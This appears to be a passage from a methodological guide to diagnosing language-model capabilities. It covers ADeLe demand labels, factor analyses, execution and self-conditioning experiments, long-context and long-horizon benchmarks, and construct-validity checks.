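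The team measured its predictions by AUC, the ranking measure Saban used for FailureScope, on which 0.5 is no better than guessing. The average AUC, weighted towards the stronger models, was 0.84 for new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 for tasks the program had not seen and 0.75 for entirely new benchmarks. AUC isn't the percentage of correct predictions, so these figures can't be compared directly with the 88% accuracy that Microsoft reports.

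A language model trained to predict success from the text of each question also reached 0.84 on familiar tasks, but it dropped to 0.79 on new tasks and fell much further than ADeLe on new benchmarks. Training it took 300 hours of computing for each model tested, while training ADeLe's program took four seconds once the labels existed. The demand levels evidently contain information that helps predict success on unfamiliar tasks. But ADeLe's program predicts from the demand levels, not the 18 abilities, so its success is more direct evidence for the labels than for any model's profile.

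### Profiles for the workplace

In August 2026, Prunty and colleagues combined ADeLe's labels with a measurement layout to estimate which AI systems suit which kinds of office and manual work. They wrote rubrics for 18 capabilities, such as working memory and planning, and had GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash each label about 19,500 questions from 22 benchmarks. They dropped two capabilities, controlling attention and remembering to do something later, because the two models' labels for them hardly correlated.

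Demands on the remaining 16 capabilities rose together, since difficult questions tend to require many capabilities at once. The team merged capabilities with similar patterns of demand, which left eight. This makes the estimates more stable, but a low score no longer shows which of the merged capabilities is weak. Finding that out would require writing questions that demand one without the others.

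#### The recovery test

To check whether the method could recover known abilities, the team simulated answers from 20 invented agents and estimated the agents' abilities from those answers. When strengths fully offset weaknesses, the correlation between true and estimated values averaged 0.79 across the eight capabilities. The lowest was 0.61, for integrating information, which every question requires to some degree. With a τ of 1, the average rose to 0.84 and the lowest to 0.76, so the team used that rule from then on.

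The test exposed a second ambiguity. The full formula adds a constant to z, and raising every ability by one level while lowering the constant by one leaves the predictions unchanged. With a separate constant for each agent, the method recovered the agents' relative strengths well (a correlation of 0.92) but not their overall levels (0.12). Using one constant for all the agents raised the correlation for overall levels to 0.98.

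These results are encouraging about the quantity of data but provide little evidence about real models. The team used the same rule to generate the answers and to interpret them, and it chose the rule that made abilities easiest to recover. Prunty and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that real systems follow this rule. Burden and colleagues' blind test with two groups was harder because some of the invented agents did not fit the layout.

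#### Six AI systems

The team then profiled six systems from Google and OpenAI, and the table shows averages over the six. The last column shows how strongly each estimate is tied to another. Values near 1 mean the data can barely separate the two.

| Capability | Accuracy on questions that need it | Estimated level | Strongest tie to another estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual memory | 59% | 5.6 | 0.27 |
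| Social cognition | 65% | 4.1 | 0.23 |
| Language | 59% | 4.0 | 0.40 |
| Integrating information | 59% | 3.7 | 0.33 |
| Memory for events | 56% | 3.2 | 0.31 |
| Planning actions | 57% | 2.0 | 0.61 |
| Instrumental reasoning | 57% | 1.2 | 0.66 |
| Object permanence | 46% | 0.3 | 0.73 |

Accuracy is nearly the same for most capabilities, but the estimated levels differ widely. If the estimates are right, they reveal weaknesses that accuracy scores do not show. But the three weakest capabilities are also those the data separate least well. In the recovery test, the team drew its invented agents' abilities from a distribution centred on 3 with a standard deviation of 0.8, so values as extreme as the estimates of 5.6 and 0.3 would almost never have occurred. The test therefore gives little assurance that the method can measure such values accurately.

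For the workplace side, 410 employees chose the most important activities in their jobs and divided 100 points among the capabilities each activity needs. They rated how much a capability matters, not how much of it the work demands, so the scores can be used to compare systems but not to estimate their chance of success. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first for all 18 activities, from solving problems to building rapport with clients. The results differed so little between activities that a company choosing one of these systems would have learned little more from scores on eight capabilities than from a single overall ranking.

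### One general factor or many capabilities

Some researchers think that a single ranking captures most of what there is to know. Psychologists have known since the early twentieth century that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and they attribute this to a general factor called g. Language models show a similar pattern. To study it, researchers use factor analysis, which explains the scores of many models through a few hidden quantities:

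$$x = Lf + e$$

Here x is the list of one model's scores, f holds that model's hidden factors, L gives the influence of each factor on each test, and e is error specific to each test. The program chooses L to reproduce the correlations between tests across all the models. Researchers don't have to label any questions, but they do have to decide afterwards what the factors mean.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* reviews earlier analyses by Burnell and colleagues (2023), Ilić and Gignac (2024) and Ruan and colleagues (2024), and adds a much larger one. Ruan's team used principal component analysis, a method related to factor analysis but without an error term.

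| Analysis | Models | Largest factor |
|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 33% of the variation that tests share |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 66% of the variation in scores |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | About 80% of the variation in scores |
| *Quantifying construct validity* | 4,395 | 72% of the variation that tests share |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable, but in the three larger samples one factor dominates. If it were the only factor, a failed task would show only that the task was too hard for the model, and there would be no specific missing capability to look for. Other evidence is needed to show that capabilities are separate, such as scores on mathematics tests correlating more strongly with each other than with scores on history tests.

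#### Separating scale from capability

The thesis argues that the dominant factor is largely a stand-in for scale, which it measures by the number of parameters, the adjustable values that a model learns in training. Its alternative, the structured capabilities model, makes each hidden factor depend on a model's size n:

$$f = w \log n + \varepsilon$$

The term ε allows models of the same size to differ. The thesis also transforms the scores to fit a success curve that allows for guessing, since a model that guesses at random still gets about half of all yes-or-no questions right. In the combined model, a single factor no longer dominates, and the three largest factors explain 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation.

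Most of this seems to come from the transformation. With the scores transformed but size left out, the three largest factors explained 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as with size included. Including size improved two standard measures that balance fit against complexity, but other measures of fit got slightly worse. One factor may therefore dominate the ordinary analysis partly because of the assumption that scores rise in a straight line with ability.

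The thesis also tested whether its factors help predict results on a new task. It left out each of 19 tasks in turn, fitted the models to the lowest 80% of scores on that task and predicted the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured model, 1.47 for Ruan's method and 3.56 for a prediction from size alone. The structured model's advantage over Ruan's method was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single task.

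Size alone did much worse than either, so the factors must reflect more than the number of parameters. In the thesis, removing the estimated effect of size from the scores lowered the average correlation between tasks only from 0.64 to 0.48, so something else also makes models good or bad at many tasks together. The amount and quality of their training data are plausible candidates, since a parameter count measures neither.

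#### How far the two readings conflict

In the supplement to the *Nature* article, Zhou and colleagues object that the results of factor analysis depend on which models are in the sample, so that one analysis finds three factors and another finds one. ADeLe estimates each model's abilities from that model's results alone, so adding another model to the study doesn't change the estimates.

A general factor is also compatible with specific weaknesses. For example, three models could have arithmetic and tracking abilities of 3 and 1, 4 and 2, and 5 and 3. One factor explains every difference between them, because any model that is better at arithmetic is better at tracking by the same amount. But all three are two levels weaker at tracking than at arithmetic, which an evaluator would need to know to work out why one of them fails long ledgers. Factor analysis would miss this shared weakness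 because it explains only how models differ from each other.

Defenders of the general factor can point to Zhou and colleagues' finding that six of the ADeLe scales predicted success nearly as well as the full set, so prediction alone gives little reason to believe in 18 separate abilities. The claim that a model is weaker at tracking than at arithmetic also assumes that level 3 means the same on both scales. Prunty and colleagues say they do not assume this about their own scales. The low figure for object permanence in their table might partly reflect a rubric that assigns low levels to hard questions.

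The best evidence for a specific weakness comes from a single model's results on tasks that vary one demand while keeping the others the same. If the model's success rate falls steeply as tasks require more tracking but barely changes as they require more arithmetic, a general lack of ability doesn't explain the pattern.

### Human scales and machine labels

The scales come mostly from the study of people. Zhou and colleagues adapted their cognitive scales from human mental testing, research on animals and earlier work on AI, and they call all such lists "culture-laden". Scales that people can understand make explanations clearer, but models may do the same work differently. Prunty and colleagues give the example of programming, where people rely heavily on planning and remembered procedures, while models often succeed by matching patterns. A rubric could therefore rate a task as requiring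 a lot of planning when a model hardly needs to plan to do it.

Using a language model as the labeller introduces another source of error. In the ADeLe study, GPT-4o's labels correlated well with the consensus of five people, at 0.86 on average. Prunty and colleagues' two labellers agreed less with each other, with correlations from 0.38 to 0.81 on the capabilities the study kept. Some of the differences were systematic, with GPT-4o giving higher ratings for flexible thinking and Gemini 3 Flash for factual memory.

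If a labeller rates every question half a level too high on one scale, every model's estimated ability on that scale will also be half a level too high, because the success curve depends only on the gap between ability and demand. This doesn't affect comparisons between models, but it distorts comparisons between one model's strengths and weaknesses. An evaluator can guard against it by having a second model label the questions and checking whether the suspected weakness still appears.

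The samples of AI systems are small or contain many closely related models. ADeLe's 15 models come from three families, and four of them are versions of Qwen that learned from the same DeepSeek model. Even the 4,395 models in the thesis probably amount to far fewer independent cases. Ilić and Gignac used an earlier version of the same public leaderboard, and only 591 of 3,862 models remained after they removed redundant ones.

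Most of these systems are also well behind today's best. OpenAI's o1, the strongest model in the ADeLe preprint, answered 84% of the questions correctly and often succeeded even at level 5. For such models, the difficulty at which the success rate drops to half can lie beyond the hardest questions available. To estimate that point, the curve fit assumes that success is zero at level 20 and gives this assumed point half of the total weight. An ability estimate above 5 therefore depends partly on the assumption, and measuring where newer models start to fail will require harder questions.

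## Designing a test that isolates one capability

Existing benchmarks rarely vary one demand while keeping the others the same, so an evaluator who suspects a particular weakness usually has to build her own test. She can do this in seven steps.

1. Remove every demand except the target. If she can't remove one, she supplies whatever the model would need to meet it.
2. Generate new items by rule, so that no model has seen the answers before.
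3. Include one setting that raises the target demand and nothing else.
4. Add control conditions, which are versions of the test that differ from the main one in a single demand.
5. Close shortcuts.
6. Collect human results where the claim depends on them.
7. Fix the scoring before running any model.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025), which grew out of the dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*, follows most of these steps. The models in that dispute often began a long puzzle correctly and then went wrong. Sinha, Arun and colleagues suggest that the models knew what to do but made mistakes while doing it. They call the ability to carry out a known plan "execution" and built a test that requires little else.

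### Supplying the plan and the knowledge

The team started with an everyday task for an AI agent, choosing a flight. The agent looks up each flight's times, baggage rules and price, and combines them with what it has already found. It also has to plan what to look up, and it needs some knowledge of air travel. The test still requires the agent to look up and combine information, but supplies the plan and the knowledge of air travel.

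At the start, the model receives a dictionary that pairs 100 common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. This is all the knowledge it needs. On each turn it then receives one or more of the words, called keys, which tell it exactly what to look up next. The model finds their numbers, adds them to a running total and reports the new total:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \sum_{i=1}^{K} D[k_{t,i}]$$

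Here S_t is the total after turn t, D is the dictionary and K is the number of keys per turn. If "alarm" is worth 88 and "coach" is worth −31, a model that receives both on the first turn should answer 57. If the next two keys are worth −64 and −32, it should then answer −39.

A program draws new numbers for every run, so a model can't have memorised the answers. The team chose short words and small numbers to avoid errors caused by tokenization. They also made the range of numbers wide enough that a second mistake would rarely cancel an earlier one.

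The length of the task depends on the number of turns and the number of keys per turn, which the team varied separately. When the total number of steps stayed the same, Qwen3-32B did worse with many short turns, while Gemma3-12B did worst at medium turn lengths. An evaluator who changed both settings at once would not know which one had caused a failure.

### From step accuracy to task length

As in the ledger calculation, suppose that a model gets each step right with probability p, independently, and never repairs a mistake. It then completes H steps in a row with probability p^H. To find the length at which it succeeds with probability s, set the two equal and take logarithms:

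$$p^H = s \quad\Rightarrow\quad H \ln p = \ln s \quad\Rightarrow\quad H_s(p) = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

Sinha and colleagues call H the horizon length. It rises steeply as p approaches 1:

| Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

When per-step accuracy is high, the 50% horizon (the task length at which a model succeeds half the time) is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. An improvement from 99% to 99.5% would hardly show on a benchmark of single steps, but it raises the horizon from 69 steps to 138.

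The formula also shows why task length is a useful difficulty setting. A model with 99% step accuracy would succeed on 13% of 200-step tasks, and one with 99.9% would succeed on 82%.

### Where the errors come from

The team first tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, giving them one key per turn and telling them to answer without writing out any working. Five of the seven got the first step right in every run. Yet within 15 turns, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

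Small, constant errors are unlikely to explain this. If a model gets the first step right in all 100 runs, its true accuracy on that step is probably at least 97%. At a constant 97%, it would get through 15 steps about 63% of the time. The team also measured each turn separately, counting a correct update even if the total before it was wrong, and found that accuracy fell in later turns. The formula assumes a constant p, which doesn't hold for these models, so the table can't be used to predict their horizons from their first-step accuracy.

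#### Simpler versions of the task

To find out which part of the task was hard, the team ran three versions that each leave something out:

| Version | Look up a number | Add | Keep a total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval only | Yes | No | No | Nearly perfect |
| Addition only | No | Yes | No | Nearly perfect |
| Running sum of given numbers | No | Yes | Yes | Slow decline |
| Full task | Yes | Yes | Yes | Much faster decline |

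Sinha and colleagues conclude that managing the total is the main source of error. The last two rows complicate this, because the models kept a total much better when they didn't also have to look numbers up. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), models from the same Qwen3 family kept a written counter correctly when they only had to add 1 each time. So "can't keep a value up to date" is too broad a name for the weakness, because these models start to fail only when the update itself takes some work.

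The table also lacks a version in which the model looks up a number and adds it to another without keeping a running total. An evaluator could print a second number beside each key and ask only for the sum of that number and the one the model looks up. If accuracy then fell over the turns as it does in the full task, the cause would be doing two operations at once, and keeping a running total would contribute little.

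#### Editing the model's past answers

Two explanations remained for the decline from turn to turn: the growing length of the conversation, and self-conditioning, in which a model's earlier mistakes lead to new ones. In an ordinary run, the length of the conversation and the number of earlier mistakes increase together.

Sinha and colleagues separated the effect of a model's earlier errors from the effect of a long history by rewriting the history. They replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, choosing what share would be wrong, and then measured accuracy at turn 100. The history was the same length every time, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the errors in it.

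Even when the history contained no errors, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which is the effect of length. As the team added errors to the history, accuracy fell further, which is the effect of self-conditioning. They attribute this to the fact that a language model learns to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of wrong answers is likely to continue with more of them.

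Larger models overcame the first effect but not the second. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but still got worse as the share of errors in it rose. Telling models to check their earlier totals gave mixed results, partly because the checking filled the context window. Deleting all but the most recent turns helped considerably, but this works only for tasks like this one, where the next answer doesn't depend on anything before the last total.

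With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models did not show the effect. They were equally accurate at turn 100 whether the earlier answers in the history were all wrong or all correct. The team suggests this may be because the models' extra training rewards them for getting the task right rather than for continuing the text, or because the software removes their earlier reasoning from the history. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is correct. Asking ordinary models to write out their steps did not remove the effect, at least for the Gemma3 models, though the team warns that it is hard to plant errors in written steps without making the text contradict itself.

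#### Checking that the model still has the information

A different control is useful when a model may have the information it needs but not use it. *MWE-ECL* (2026) tests whether a situation described much earlier in a text changes how a model interprets a phrase that usually means something else. A model that chooses the usual meaning may have lost track of the description, or it may still have access to it and favour the usual meaning anyway. The test therefore includes a question that asks only for the description, and a version without the description to measure how strongly the model prefers the usual meaning. If the model can report the description but still misinterprets the phrase, a better memory for long texts wouldn't fix the problem.

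### Longer chains of reasoning

The running sum became much easier once models could reason before answering. For this experiment, Sinha and colleagues gave the model all the keys in a single turn and searched for the largest number it could add correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 managed no more than six. Reasoning models did far better:

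| Model (2025) | Steps in one turn at 80% success | Implied errors, if constant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 steps |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 500 |

The last column applies the horizon formula in reverse. GPT-5's step accuracy would be about 99.99% and Claude Sonnet 4's about 99.95%, a difference that almost no ordinary benchmark could detect. The step counts are approximate because cost limited the team to between 20 and 50 runs per model. With 50 runs, a measured success rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. GPT-5's lead is too large to be explained by that margin, but the order of Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 could easily change with more runs.

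*LongCoT* (Motwani and colleagues, ICML 2026) uses harder steps. Its 2,500 expert-designed problems cover chemistry, mathematics, computer science, chess and logic. Each has a short question and an answer that a program can check, but solving it takes tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens of reasoning through a network of interdependent steps. Leading models can handle each step separately, but when the benchmark was released, GPT-5.2 solved 9.8% of the problems and Gemini 3 Pro solved 6.1%.

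The LongCoT team attributes the failures to limits in long-horizon reasoning, but occasional mistakes on individual steps could produce the same score. A model with an independent 97.7% chance of getting each step right would solve about 9.8% of 100-step problems. An evaluator could check for this with the comparison used for the joined school mathematics problems. LongCoT also leaves the planning to the model, so a low score could come from poor planning or poor execution.

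Zhang and Khattab argue in *A Mini Exercise on the Mismanaged Geniuses Hypothesis (RLMs on LongCoT)* that the harness was partly responsible. They ran GPT-5.2 on LongCoT-mini, a set of 500 easier problems, in a harness that lets the model write code and hand parts of a problem to other copies of itself.

| Setup | All | Maths | Chemistry | Computing | Logic | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
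| GPT-5.2 alone | 38.7% | 26.0% | 37.0% | 40.4% | 53.6% | 36.6% |
| GPT-5.2 in the harness | 50.6% | 5.6% | 50.0% | 11.0% | 86.7% | 93.0% |

Scores rose overall but fell sharply in mathematics and computing. Most of the failures in those subjects were runs that timed out because the model tried every possibility by brute force. Zhang and Khattab then had Claude Code, a programming agent, read the transcripts and write advice for the model, such as how to break up a problem and when not to use brute force. With this advice, the score in the harness rose to 65.6%. Similar advice without the harness generally lowered the score.

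Much of what looked like a limit on reasoning therefore depended on how the model organised its work. But the 65.6% doesn't measure the same thing as the 38.7%, because in chess and logic the model could write a program to search for the answer, which removes much of the reasoning LongCoT is supposed to test. The advice also came from failures on the same 500 problems, so it may help less on new ones.

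Newer models still do worse as tasks get longer. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code for 3D scenes in which one event has to set off the next. On one of its tasks, GPT-6 Astra's score with 13 stages was about a fifth of its score on short sequences. Its score fell much less when it worked inside OpenAI's Codex programming tool. Longer scenes also contain more to build, so the number of stages may not be the only cause of the decline.

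### Closing shortcuts

If a test is meant to measure step-by-step reasoning, a model that solves a chess problem by writing a search program is using a shortcut, though a customer might be happy with the result. The running sum test may also allow a shortcut. When all the keys arrive in one turn, a model could in theory look up all the numbers and add them in parallel rather than in sequence. No model the team tested could do this for more than a few numbers, but a future one might learn to.

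Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the single-turn experiment using a task with no known parallel method of this kind. Each key stood for a 2 × 2 matrix, a grid of four numbers, and the model had to multiply the matrices in order. Without written reasoning, no model could multiply even two matrices, but with it they again did much better. In the version with many turns, the model can't use a parallel method because it doesn't see the next key until it has answered.

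Other shortcuts come from the wording of the questions. A popular way to test whether models can use long documents is to hide one sentence in a long text and ask about it. The question usually repeats some words from the hidden sentence, so the model can find the sentence by matching those words, without connecting its meaning to that of the question.

*NoLiMa* (2025), short for "no literal matching", removes most of the words shared by the question and the hidden sentence. In one example, the hidden sentence is about a character who lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. The model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. The team also filtered the surrounding text, with manual checks, to remove passages that might distract the model or suggest a different answer.

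This design also requires outside knowledge, so a model might fail because it doesn't know where the opera house is. *NoLiMa* controls for this by asking the same questions about texts of under 1,000 tokens. GPT-4o answered 99.3% of those correctly, so it had the knowledge, but it scored only 69.7% on texts of 32,000 tokens. At that length, 11 models lost more than half of their short-text score.

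Those figures don't yet show that the missing words caused the drop, because a long text could be hard in any case. For that, the team gave Llama 3.3 70B three kinds of questions about texts of 32,000 tokens:

| Question | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats words from the hidden sentence | Who lives next to the Semper Opera House? | 98.5% |
| Needs one connection | Who has been to Dresden? | 56.2% |
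| Needs two connections | Who has been to Saxony, the state that contains Dresden? | 25.9% |

The length was the same each time, so length alone can't explain the results. An evaluator who used only the first kind of question would have concluded that this model handles long texts almost perfectly.

More recent models have largely overcome the version with one connection. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) uses questions based on NoLiMa and counts an answer only if the model also identifies the right evidence. With texts of a million characters (very roughly 250,000 tokens), Gemini 3 Flash scored 100%, GPT-5 scored 94% and GPT-4.1 scored 81%. Even strong models lost more accuracy when they had to combine several pieces of evidence. The data and marking differ from NoLiMa's, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but a model that scores 100% on much longer texts no longer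 has the weakness that NoLiMa found in 2025, at least for simple questions.

### When human results are needed

A test doesn't always need human results. The finding that models get worse after seeing their own errors comes from comparing a model with itself, so data on people couldn't overturn it. But Sinha and colleagues also contrast their models with people, who they say usually improve with practice, and they didn't test any people on the running sum. The result of such a test isn't obvious, because someone adding two-digit numbers mentally for 100 turns might well get faster for a while and then tire.

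A fair comparison would follow Firestone's rules and put the same limits on people and models. People would see the dictionary and their earlier answers on a screen, but would have no pencil or calculator. If the claim were about reasoning models, people could have scratch paper. Human results are essential for tests like ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, because these tests are meant to show that people can solve what machines can't. Human results can also expose faulty items in any test. If several careful people give the same "wrong" answer, the evaluator should check her answer key.

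### Fixing the scoring in advance

An evaluator who picks a scoring rule after seeing the results can usually find one that supports her hypothesis. At a step accuracy of 99.9%, for example, a model's horizon is 693 steps if she requires 50% success and 223 if she requires 80%. Neither threshold is wrong, but switching from 80% to 50% would roughly triple the model's reported horizon.

The pass mark had an even larger effect in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), a set of 46 long tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Each task gives partial credit, up to a maximum of 1. With a pass mark of 0.95, the best model, Grok 4.5, passed 13 tasks (28.3%), and GPT-5.6 Sol passed 7. With a pass mark of 1, most models passed none. Grok 4.5's average credit was 0.51, which includes partial progress on failed tasks that the pass rate leaves out.

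Before the first run, the evaluator should write down:

- what counts as success, and whether a mistake that the model later repairs counts against it;
- how many runs she will make, and what result would count against her explanation;
- whether the model may write out its reasoning or use tools;
- how she will treat refusals, cheating and answers in the wrong format.

The last point affected the execution study. The team required a single number in a marked answer field, and Qwen3-8B sometimes wrote "39 + 51 = 90" there. That answer is correct, but the team counted it as an error because the experiment was meant to measure what models could do without written working. Most models broke the format around 10% of the time, and Qwen3-8B did so more often. The team reported each model's rate, so readers can see that format errors didn't cause the main result, even if they disagree with the rule.

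The study's main measure is whether a model has made any mistake so far, so a model gets no credit for correcting itself. This suits a ledger in which every subtotal matters, but it would be too strict for a program that a developer can test and fix before anyone uses it.

### Generating tests automatically

Designing one careful test can take weeks, and an evaluator may have dozens of suspected weaknesses. In *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models*, Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli (2025) describe ACE, a system in which a language model does most of this work. They call it the scientist model and used OpenAI's o4-mini. For mathematics, ACE worked as follows.

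1. The scientist model divided mathematics into 10 areas and those into 78 capabilities, such as integrating functions of several variables.
2. For each capability, it wrote a description, sample problems and a scoring method.
3. It generated new problems and solved them.
4. In a separate pass, it checked each solution and discarded those it judged wrong.

This produced 8,529 problems, about 109 for each capability. To save money, ACE can also estimate a model's score on capabilities it hasn't tested. It turns the descriptions into points on a map, with similar capabilities close together, and assumes that a model's scores change smoothly from one point to the next. It then tests whichever capability would most reduce the remaining uncertainty across the map. The smoothness assumption is risky for diagnosis because the estimate would hide a weakness confined to one capability if the model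 has mastered the related ones.

The team checked 180 problems by hand and found that the scientist model had solved 172 correctly and eight incorrectly. Its checking pass caught seven of the eight errors but also threw out 14 correct solutions. Only one of the 159 problems it kept had a wrong answer, a lower error rate than many human-written benchmarks have. With a sample of that size, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%.

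The discarded problems deserve as much attention as the accepted ones, because the test will be too easy if the scientist model tends to reject correct solutions to difficult problems. Reviewers also found rounding errors, problems that referred to earlier problems, and many nearly identical problems within a capability, which provide much less evidence than the same number of varied problems would.

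A larger gap is that a problem with a correct answer can still be a poor test of one capability. The hand check established whether the answers were right, but not whether a model could also fail a problem labelled "Bayesian inference" because of long arithmetic or confusing wording. Someone still has to list what each type of problem requires and write the control conditions. Afkanpour and colleagues also acknowledge that a single scientist model may introduce its own biases, and suggest using several different models to write and check the problems.

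*The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes a growing body of later work that uses evaluation to find systematic mistakes and then generates data to correct them. For diagnosis, the evaluator needs to keep her test separate from this process. If the developer trains a model on problems from the same generator, the model may learn the style of those problems, and the evaluator will need a different set to find out whether it has gained the capability.

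### What a pure test leaves out

Adding 2,000 numbers without a calculator is not a practical use of a language model, but the running sum is informative because it leaves out almost everything that makes real work difficult. For the same reason, a good score on it is only weak evidence that a model can do real work. Sinha and colleagues describe improvement on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. Even "necessary" may be too strong for an agent that can use a program to add the numbers.

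Failures on realistic tests are hard to trace to one missing capability. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* shows that leading agents fail most of its tasks, which matters to anyone who wants to give them such work, but each failure could have many causes. *LongDS-Bench* tries to stay realistic and still diagnose the causes by labelling transcripts. No model it tested reached 50% average accuracy, and it attributes 52% to 69% of the failures to long-horizon errors, most often cascading ones. Those percentages depend on the labellers' judgement, whereas the execution study edited the models' histories and so didn't need anyone to judge causes.

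Tests that isolate one capability are most valuable when realistic tests have missed a weakness. For example, *Physics of Language Models* (2026) used a very simple recall test to find a weakness in attention-free models that had matched competing models on standard benchmarks.

To see whether self-conditioning matters outside their own test, Sinha and colleagues examined transcripts that other researchers had labelled, looking for agents that kept repeating or building on earlier mistakes. They found this behaviour in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, a test for general assistants, 33% on the simulated shop WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld, which simulates household chores in text. This makes the effect plausible in practice, but an agent can also repeat a mistake because it doesn't know what else to try, and nobody tested whether the agents would have succeeded with different histories.

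An evaluator can close some of this gap by restoring the missing demands one at a time. Starting from the running sum, she could replace the dictionary with a list of flights and the numbers with their prices. Next she could put each price in a page of search results, and finally stop telling the model which flights to look up. If the model does well until it has to find the prices in the search results, she should look for a weakness in finding information. If it fails only when it has to choose the flights itself, poor execution did not cause the failure.

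## Checking that the test measures the capability

Even a carefully designed test can measure the wrong thing. The cup test from the ledger example was meant to show whether a model could keep a value up to date. One model might fail because it handles long lists of similar sentences badly, and another might pass because it saw many cup puzzles in training. Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a test measures what its makers claim it does.

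### Four checks

The evaluator can check the cup test in four ways:

| Check | What she does | What a bad result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Compares models' scores with their scores on other tests of tracking, such as updating stock records | The scores depend on something peculiar to the cups, or "tracking" is really several unrelated capabilities |
| Separation | Compares the scores with those on tests of other capabilities, such as vocabulary | The test measures something broader, such as general strength |
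| Prediction | Uses the scores to predict which models will fail new ledgers | Tracking explains little of the difference between models on ledgers |
| Repair | Improves a model's tracking alone, then gives it ledgers again | Poor tracking did not cause the failures, or the model lacks something else as well |

Agreement and separation depend on correlations across many models, and differences in size can distort them. Suppose that scores on the cup test and on a vocabulary test each have a correlation of 0.8 with model size but otherwise have nothing in common. They will still correlate with each other at 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. The evaluator can remove the effect of size with a partial correlation:

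$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

Here x and y are the scores on the two tests and z is model size. The partial correlation between the cup and vocabulary tests is zero. If the cup test correlates at 0.85 with the stock records test, and both correlate with size at 0.8, their partial correlation is (0.85 − 0.64)/0.36, or 0.58, so they share something besides size. The structured capabilities model builds a similar correction into factor analysis.

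Random error lowers the correlation between tests. If each test is so short that it correlates at only 0.6 with a second version of itself, two tests of the same capability will correlate at only about 0.6. An evaluator who finds low agreement should try longer tests before concluding that the tests don't measure the same capability.

To check whether the test predicts failures, she writes down which models she expects to fail a new set of ledgers before she runs the models on it. Weak models tend to fail everything, so her predictions mean little unless they are more accurate than predictions based on each model's overall score.

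Repair goes further than supplying an intermediate answer. A hint takes over one step of one attempt, while a repair changes the model so that it can do the step itself, which should also raise its score on the targeted test. She could train the model to track values in tasks that resemble neither cups nor ledgers, and give a second copy the same amount of training on something unrelated. Compared with that copy, the trained model can show four results:

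| | Ledgers improve | Ledgers do not improve |
|---|---|---|
| Cup test improves | Both the diagnosis and the test gain support | The model learned something specific to the test, or ledgers need something else it lacks |
| Cup test does not improve | The training helped in another way, or the cup test does not measure tracking | The training probably failed to improve tracking, so the diagnosis remains open |

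### How often benchmark designers check

Few published benchmarks come with much evidence of this kind. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. They used keywords to narrow 46,114 articles from six leading conferences to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini screened out most of those. A team of 29 experts then chose the final set and answered 21 questions about each article, covering what the benchmark's designers say it measures, how they select and score its tasks, and what they conclude.

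| Practice | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines what it measures | 78.2% |
| Presents evidence of its construct validity | 53.4% |
| Makes a comparison with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| Makes a comparison with human results | 32.4% |
| Makes a comparison with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

The targets are less clear than the 78.2% suggests, because nearly half of those definitions (47.8%) concern something that researchers define in conflicting ways or don't define clearly. The 35.2% may also overstate how many designers checked agreement, since it includes comparisons of any kind, not only correlations between scores.

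The coding involved judgement, and most articles had one main reviewer. On 46 articles that the team reviewed twice, average agreement was 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Coding errors could move the figures by several points, but they are unlikely to raise the 16% figure to a majority. The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to benchmark designers:

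1. Define the target precisely, and measure its parts separately.
2. Measure only the target. If the test also needs a strict answer format or outside knowledge, test those on their own.
3. Choose tasks that represent the whole range the claim covers.
4. Report the limitations of any data taken from earlier tests.
5. Prepare for contamination, where test questions end up in training data, for example by keeping some questions back.
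6. Report the uncertainty in every main score, and justify the number of questions.
7. Analyse the errors, and find out whether they come from the target or from something else.
8. Explain why the test is a valid measure, and compare it with existing ones.

They illustrate the third with AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. The problem writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score doesn't predict how it would do with larger numbers. No item on the list corresponds to repair, perhaps because the people who design benchmarks often don't train models.

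Bean and colleagues also apply the list to GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. They judge it generally valid as a measure of school mathematics but are more cautious about treating it as a measure of logical reasoning, because some of its difficulty comes from reading comprehension, which its designers did not separate from reasoning. Models also do markedly worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because some of the originals had leaked into their training data.

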